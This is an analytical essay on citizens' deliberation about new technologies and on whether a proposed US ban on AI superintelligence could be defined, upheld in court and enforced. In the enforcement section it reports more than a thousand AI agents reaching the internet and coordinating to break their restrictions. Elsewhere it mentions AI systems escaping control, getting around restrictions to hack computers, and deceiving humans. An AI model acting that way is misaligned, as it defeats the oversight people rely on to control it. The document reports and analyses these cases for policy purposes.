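Deliberation can change people's minds about a capability before anyone builds it. The usual method is a mini-public, a group of citizens, chosen by lot or to resemble the population, who hear evidence and discuss it before giving a judgment. In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a large random sample and send everyone in it a balanced briefing. Participants then talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree with each other. Afterwards the organisers repeat the survey, ideally also surveying a control group that didn't take part, and compare the answers.

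There is some reason to expect principled objections to respond to moral argument. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a conference talk by Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), reported that opposition to genetically engineered food responded specifically to moral counter-arguments. Someone who thinks scientists are playing God won't care much about a toxicology study but may listen to an argument about what playing God means. Anyone who wants to know whether a moral objection is well founded should therefore present people with moral arguments as well as data.

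Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in October 2023 with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, participants were on the whole more positive about AI's effect on society. Meta, which builds such chatbots, commissioned the poll. Participants were asked how chatbots should behave, but not whether companies should stop building more capable ones, so the result is weak evidence about support for a ban.

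In two English citizens' juries in 2019, 36 people spent five days considering the choice between AI systems that couldn't explain their decisions and less accurate ones that could. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, most jurors chose accuracy. They cared more about explanations when the system was screening job applicants or deciding what to do with offenders. Like the people in the surveys, they objected to particular uses and had reasons for treating them differently.

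Citizens' juries on embryo editing have also been more permissive than the international statements that called for a halt. In Canberra in June 2021, about two dozen members of the Australian public spent four days discussing under what conditions, if any, genome editing might be acceptable, and they were open to medical uses under strict oversight. In Britain in 2022, a jury of 21 people discussed whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions, and a large majority said it should.

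The British jurors all had personal experience of genetic conditions, as patients, carriers or relatives, so they knew the diseases better than most people and had more to gain from embryo editing. Their verdict shows that people who understand the benefits can accept embryo editing after hearing the objections. But the organisers didn't choose them to represent the British public, which might reach a different verdict.

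### The consultation on mitochondrial donation

Britain's fertility regulator went furthest in linking deliberation to a law. In 2012 it consulted the public on mitochondrial donation, the inherited change that Parliament later allowed. Members of the public met twice in workshops, with time in between to learn about the technique. The regulator also surveyed about a thousand randomly chosen people, held open meetings, ran a discussion with patients, and let anyone answer an online questionnaire. In March 2013 it told the government it had found general support for the treatment, provided it was safe enough and clinics were well regulated.

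The written responses to the Department of Health's 2014 draft regulations gave a different impression, with roughly 1,150 of about 1,850 opposed. Campaigners complained that the government had ignored a majority. But anyone could respond, and people who strongly oppose a proposal are more likely to write than people who mildly approve of it. The workshops and the survey were therefore better evidence of public opinion, though the written responses better showed how strongly opponents felt. A parliament needs to know both. In this case, Parliament voted three to one in favour of the regulations.

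The critics' complaint about language was stronger. The government adopted a working definition of genetic modification that covered only the DNA in a cell's nucleus, so it could say that mitochondrial donation wasn't genetic modification. Newspapers wrote about "three-parent babies". Neither description is neutral, and people who learn about a technique from an official briefing will tend to think about it in the briefing's terms.

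In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in Britain after mitochondrial donation. All eight babies were healthy.

### Who picks the evidence?

Learning more about a new technology does not always make people accept it. In 2003, the British government sponsored hundreds of public meetings on genetically modified crops as part of a national debate called *GM Nation?*, and collected about 37,000 feedback forms, most of them hostile to the crops. Since opponents were more likely to attend, the organisers also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the issue and gave them two weeks to look into it on their own between discussions. These people became more willing to believe in some of the benefits, such as cheaper medicines, but also more worried about the risks. The organisers concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with the subject.

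The 77 looked for their own evidence, while most mini-publics get a briefing and a list of witnesses from the organisers. Whoever chooses the witnesses can affect the verdict without lying, for instance by inviting three doctors and one theologian. Fishkin's answer is an advisory committee with members from every side, who must all accept the briefing. That works if everyone agrees on what the sides are. On superintelligence, the committee would have to decide whether to invite people who expect it to kill everyone and people who think it will never exist, and how many of each.

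Discussion alone can also distort opinion. In 2005, Cass Sunstein and two colleagues had about sixty people in Colorado discuss subjects such as climate change, in liberal groups in Boulder and conservative groups in Colorado Springs. The discussions moved the liberals further left and the conservatives further right, and reduced disagreement within each group. Good mini-publics mix people with different views and use moderators to prevent this. But if nearly everyone in a country starts out uneasy about AI, most members of a representative group will be uneasy too, and they may reinforce one another's unease.

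### Can a few dozen people bind everyone?

Even if a jury of 21 people were chosen at random and run perfectly, its vote could differ by about 21 percentage points either way from what the whole population would decide under the same conditions. Seventeen votes out of 21 would therefore be convincing evidence that most of the population would agree, but twelve would not be. An assembly of a few hundred people would reduce this error, as would several separate juries that reached the same verdict.

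A mini-public is useful because its members change their minds as they learn. But the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that by the end they may no longer agree with the people they were chosen to represent, a problem that larger samples don't solve. Everyone else would then have to defer to strangers whose reasoning they haven't followed and whom they can't vote out. This applies whether the mini-public wants to impose a ban or lift one.

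In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens considered the constitutional ban on abortion, which many politicians had thought too politically risky to address. After five weekends of evidence and discussion, 64% of the members who voted recommended allowing abortion for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban in a referendum by 66% to 34%. The assembly had no binding power, but it showed politicians that people could discuss the subject calmly and reach a decision.

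The public doesn't always accept what a deliberating group recommends. In Ontario, 94 of the 103 members of a citizens' assembly recommended a new voting system, and 63% of voters rejected it in 2007. Many of those voters knew little about the proposal or the assembly. If a similar group concluded after months of study that superintelligence was acceptable under certain conditions, a public that hadn't taken part might still refuse. The "strong public buy-in" required by the superintelligence statement would then be missing, even though the best-informed citizens had consented. A legislature would have to choose between the assembly's considered view and the current view of most voters.

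## Could such a ban be defined, defended in court and enforced?

A legislature that had decided whose view of superintelligence to follow would still have to draft the ban. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one attempt, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026. That day, Axios reported, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks.

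The bill Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

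People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says means forced dissolution.

The sponsors mainly cite danger. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists recent cases of AI systems escaping control and adds that the public, not a handful of companies, must determine humanity's future. But ending the ban or the pause wouldn't require public consent.

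The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although a large majority backed the proposal in one poll. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire. Casar has already suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) identified three other serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

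### Does the definition already cover today's models?

In the September summary, superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Whether this definition covers current models depends on which humans they have to match.

Whether today's best models fit the definition depends on which humans they are compared with. They write software, draft contracts, translate dozens of languages and prove theorems, all better than a typical adult could, so they already fit it by that comparison, though they may not when compared with specialists. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two reached a contractor's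 level at analysing a data centre.

The phrase about easy modification widens the definition further. A model that can't match people by itself may do so once someone connects it to a search engine and lets it work for a day, so its developer would have to guess what other people might add.

The sponsors narrowed the definition before they introduced the bill. The table compares the narrowed definition with those in the preamble to the superintelligence statement and in S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill to test advanced AI. The S. 2938 entry follows the description in Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The right-hand column is a judgment about the best models of late 2026.

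| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Are today's best models covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Works alone for long periods in open-ended settings, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could modify itself to evade control | Arguable |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be made to; or could disempower humanity | Probably |
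| Sanders and Casar's bill, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks; or could destroy or disempower humanity | Depends on the list of tasks |

A ban on models that beat professionals at "most" tasks has no definite meaning until someone lists the tasks. Suppose officials list 70 office tasks and 30 that involve dealing with people in person, and a model beats professionals at 60 of the office tasks and none of the others. It beats them at 60% of the tasks, so it's illegal. If the officials had grouped the same office work into 40 tasks, the model would beat professionals at about 34 of 70 tasks, or 49%, and it would be legal.

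Another part of the bill may make this argument unnecessary. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also outlaws any system with one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In their September press release, the sponsors said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its reading that the bill covers today's AI seems right. The bill also lists the capacity to deceive humans, which in the ordinary sense covers a program that bluffs at poker.

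The sponsors may be content with this result. Casar said in September that Congress should immediately ban AI systems "too powerful to control", and he thinks some already exist. For those systems, the bill would make companies withdraw products that people now use, rather than ban them in advance. Companies couldn't keep copies either, because the bill also prohibits possessing such systems.

### Thresholds that someone could measure

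The bill's limit of 10²⁵ operations avoids these problems because a company can calculate how many operations a training run will take before starting it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than the same number of operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that many, so the pause would cover models well below the current frontier.

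A count of operations measures the computing used to build a system, not what the system can do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 1.6 × 10²³ in four years, far below the limit. Officials could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover more and more university projects and ordinary products.

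Electricity is easier to check from outside. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, and *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a threshold of 20 megawatts for facilities with high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would draw roughly 15 megawatts. If each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁵ in 29 days. A company could therefore exceed the computing limit in a month while staying under the power limit. (The data centre bill would still catch it by another route, because it also covers any facility used to develop AI at scale.)

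OpenAI has suggested a measure that is closer to ability. When Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits in November on how far AI may exceed people, the yardstick came from their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first word that actually appears, p₂ to the second and so on for N words, then

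perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. A developer can check perplexity throughout training and stop before it crosses a limit.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. This training, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, can make the model much better at planning or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore obey the limit and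 still build the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

Human performance is also an awkward reference point for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that even small language models beat people at this task. A limit set at human-level perplexity would therefore permit almost no language models, and officials would need other tests to decide how far beyond human performance to set it.

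Tests for specific dangerous abilities match the reasons for a ban most closely. According to the text on Congress.wiki, S. 2938 would have the Department of Energy run such tests, including attempts to defeat a model's safeguards that are at least as strong as those expected in real life. But officials can't test a model until somebody has built it, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that a model lacks it. Regulators should probably use a count of operations to decide which developers must submit to testing, then use the results to decide what those developers may do next. That would be a licensing system, which is what Max Tegmark ended up describing when Dean Ball pressed him for a definition.

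### Why moral objections don't produce a number

All these thresholds are stand-ins for danger, and none of them measures what people find morally wrong. That is usually a role or a relationship, such as a machine serving as a priest, which a drafter can't identify by examining the model.

A developer also cannot easily leave out only the ability people object to. Abilities in a general-purpose system tend to improve together, because the same gains in language and reasoning make it better at tutoring, fraud and keeping lonely people company. They also improve gradually. If people hand over decisions to AI little by little, there may be no single release at which they stop being in charge.

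Mary Warnock's committee also had to draw a line in a gradual process. Its fourteen-day limit on embryo research worked because embryos develop on much the same timetable everywhere. AI systems have no such common timetable, and two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do.

Some moral objections can be made precise by turning them into rules for institutions. "People should remain in charge" could become a rule that only a person may sentence a defendant, dismiss a worker or order an air strike, and that this person must have the time and authority to reject a machine's advice. Inspectors can check whether institutions follow such a rule. It also addresses the worry about losing human control better than a limit on capability does, because people lose more control to a mediocre system that every official obeys than to a highly capable one confined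 to a laboratory.

However, these bans only restrict uses, so they don't satisfy someone who objects to superintelligence existing at all. To meet that objection, the drafter has to choose a stand-in, such as the number of computing operations, knowing that it will forbid some systems nobody minds. Like Warnock's fourteen-day limit, such a line can still be reasonable, at least for deciding who gets a licence.

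### How American courts would treat the ban

American courts strike down criminal laws that don't give fair warning of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury, because nobody could tell how to estimate the risk or how much was too much. The Sanders bill defines a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and its penalties extend to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Its list of six traits makes the bill more specific than the law in *Johnson*, but a defendant would still have a serious argument that it is too vague.

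Defending a ban on grounds of public morals raises a separate legal problem. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against same-sex sexual conduct. The majority held that a state's traditional view of a practice as immoral "is not a sufficient reason for upholding a law prohibiting the practice". Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, predicted "the end of all morals legislation".

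His prediction hasn't come true. After *Lawrence*, one federal appeals court upheld Alabama's ban on selling sex toys on grounds of public morality, while another struck down a similar ban in Texas. The majority in *Lawrence* relied heavily on the privacy of intimate life, and a company training a model has no comparable claim. Courts normally uphold a law on business if they can think of any legitimate purpose it might rationally serve. Reducing the risk of losing control of AI easily meets that test, so Congress wouldn't need to mention morality. If Congress disclaimed any concern about danger and banned a perfectly safe system as immoral, the outcome would be much less certain.

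A state that wants to act on moral grounds has a better precedent in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, and pork producers complained that Californians were imposing their morals on farmers in Iowa. The Supreme Court let the law stand. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "policy choices like these usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". In a part of the opinion that only two colleagues joined, he added that judges have no way to weigh some people's costs against other people's moral benefits.

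A state could use this ruling to defend a ban on selling an AI system that its voters found immoral, even if the developer was based elsewhere, as long as the ban treated local and outside companies alike. The state could not stop other states from allowing the system, and Congress could override the ban. Because so many of the laboratories are in California, a ban on development there would matter far more than one in Vermont.

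Free speech is the most serious obstacle. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court held that games are protected expression, so the state needed a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. Psychological studies that found a correlation between the games and aggression weren't enough. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, answered a colleague's description of the games by saying that "disgust is not a valid basis for restricting expression".

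If a court applied *Brown* to AI, moral unease would carry no legal weight and predictions of harm would need strong evidence, which is hard to produce for a system that doesn't exist. Courts haven't settled whether *Brown* applies. Appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech but that the government may still regulate what the code does. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida refused to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A ban on training systems that can break into computers seems to regulate what a machine does, but *Brown* would be a direct obstacle to banning systems that talk as if they were people, or banning the publication of research.

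### How European and trade judges would treat it

The European Convention on Human Rights expressly lets governments limit private life to protect morals, and *S.H. and Others v. Austria* (2011) shows how much discretion this can give them. Austrian law forbade egg donation entirely and allowed sperm donation only for insemination inside the body. Two couples who needed donors for IVF sued. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them by 13 votes to 4, because European countries had no settled consensus on the issue, which left Austria wide discretion.

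The judges accepted that moral concerns should be taken seriously in this field, but held that they "are not in themselves sufficient reasons for a complete ban" on a technique. Austria had other reasons, including fears that poor women would sell their eggs and that a child would have one genetic mother and another who gave birth. The Court also told Austria to keep the law under review because science and opinion were moving fast. Austria legalised egg donation in 2015.

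A European ban on superintelligence would probably survive a court challenge under this reasoning. People who wanted to build it would have a weaker personal claim than couples who wanted a child, and governments could also argue that it is dangerous. A patient who needed a treatment that only such a system could discover would be a more sympathetic opponent. A government would be more likely to lose if it relied on moral feeling alone or never reconsidered the ban.

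Moral reasons for a ban are easiest to defend under trade law. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that are "necessary to protect public morals". The EU relied on this exception when Canada and Norway challenged its 2009 ban on seal products, which rested on the public's horror at how hunters kill seals. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the ban could qualify as a protection of public morals. It also held that the EU didn't have to prove a risk to those morals in the way that a food safety rule needs evidence of a risk to health.

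The EU still lost part of the case over its exceptions. It allowed products from traditional Inuit hunts, but in practice this helped Inuit hunters in Greenland and hardly any in Canada. These hunts can also be as painful for seals as commercial ones. The EU tightened the exceptions the following year and kept the ban.

A government could therefore keep out foreign AI systems that its public finds immoral (the WTO's agreement on services, which would cover most online AI, has a similar exception). But it couldn't defend banning foreign superintelligence while a favoured national company or its own army kept building one.

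### Catching a violation, at home and abroad

Even a ban that survives in court can't be enforced unless violations can be detected. Satellite images and power use can reveal very large data centres, but a building full of chips looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Monitoring products doesn't help much either. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Rep. George Whitesides' office's announcement of a bill to monitor self-improving AI, notes that a laboratory's most advanced systems aren't always those the public sees.

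An AI company may not know what its own systems are doing, and a law that depends on companies' reports will miss whatever they fail to notice. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than a thousand of its agents had reached the internet and were coordinating to break their restrictions.

So inspectors would need to work inside the companies, with access to training records and unreleased models. The United States has moved a little in this direction. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders bill, and employees willing to do that might also report a secret project.

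Penalties have to be large enough to deter companies, but not so severe that prosecutors won't seek them. S. 2938's minimum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which a company spending tens of billions on data centres could treat as a running cost. A prosecutor would hesitate, however, to dissolve an AI company on which hospitals and banks relied. When the US government prosecuted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, the firm collapsed and tens of thousands of employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

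Developers could also move abroad, as the New York clinic did when it took an altered embryo to Mexico. Moving is harder for frontier AI developers because they need huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies make. Export controls, which the sponsors want to use, would slow such a move. But a finished model is a file that someone can copy to another country in hours.

Governments that don't share this unease are the hardest case. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would start the pause immediately while directing the government to seek agreements, so American companies might be the only ones pausing for some time.

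The reason for the ban affects what a rival would accept. If the United States and China both fear losing control of a superintelligence, each gains when the other stops, so an inspection agreement serves both. The inspections would have to be real, because the 1972 treaty against biological weapons had none and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. If Americans instead object on moral grounds that the Chinese government doesn't share, China gains nothing by stopping, and the United States would have to offer it something else.

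A country can still act alone on some moral objections. If Belgians think no machine should sentence a criminal, Belgium can fully satisfy them by requiring human judges, whatever happens in China. But someone who thinks humanity shouldn't share the world with a superintelligence gets almost nothing from a ban in one country.

### Writing a law for opinion that may move

Lawmakers can decide in advance what happens if public feeling changes after a ban passes. The crudest option is an end date. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 even though most polls showed majority support for keeping it. As with the rider on embryo editing, opponents only had to block a renewal. An AI ban with an end date would favour developers in the same way.

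A review clause keeps the ban in place but requires lawmakers to reconsider it. In 2002 Australia banned human cloning, both for research and for reproduction, and required an independent review within a few years. The reviewers took evidence from scientists, churches and patients, and recommended allowing research cloning under licence. The review let Parliament change the law in 2006 where opinion had moved, by allowing research cloning, while keeping the ban on cloning a baby.

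A review of an AI ban would need to assess the technical and moral reasons for it separately. Engineers can report whether a system is now controllable, and a vote or a citizens' assembly can show whether people would want it if it were. If the reviewers put both questions to one panel, they could mistake a change in the engineering for a change in the public's moral views.

The condition for ending the Sanders bill's pause fits neither question. The pause ends when the new department is fully staffed and has written rules, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or end it with quick appointments and weak rules, depending on their view of AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) leaves the decision with Congress, since data centre construction would stop until lawmakers had enacted protections against the dangers of AI. Its official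 summary quotes the superintelligence statement's demand for "strong public buy-in", but the bill's only test of that buy-in is the votes of the public's representatives.

Lawmakers who want stronger consent might require a supermajority to lift a ban. An ordinary act of Congress can't secure this, because a later majority could repeal the requirement along with the ban. A constitutional amendment could, but it would be extremely hard to pass. Joining a treaty would require the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. A supermajority rule would also let a minority block repeal, as 41 senators already can while the Senate requires 60 votes to advance most bills.

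Requiring two votes, several years apart, to lift the ban would protect better against a passing mood. Suppose settled opinion is against lifting it, but a burst of enthusiasm would produce a majority for doing so 30% of the time. If moods several years apart are unrelated, requiring two votes would cut the chance of lifting the ban by mistake from 30% to 9%. If settled opinion favours lifting the ban and each vote has a 90% chance of passing, both would pass 81% of the time. A later Congress could repeal this rule too, but it would have to do so openly. Even when the second vote confirmed the first, patients would wait several more years for any cures the system could find.
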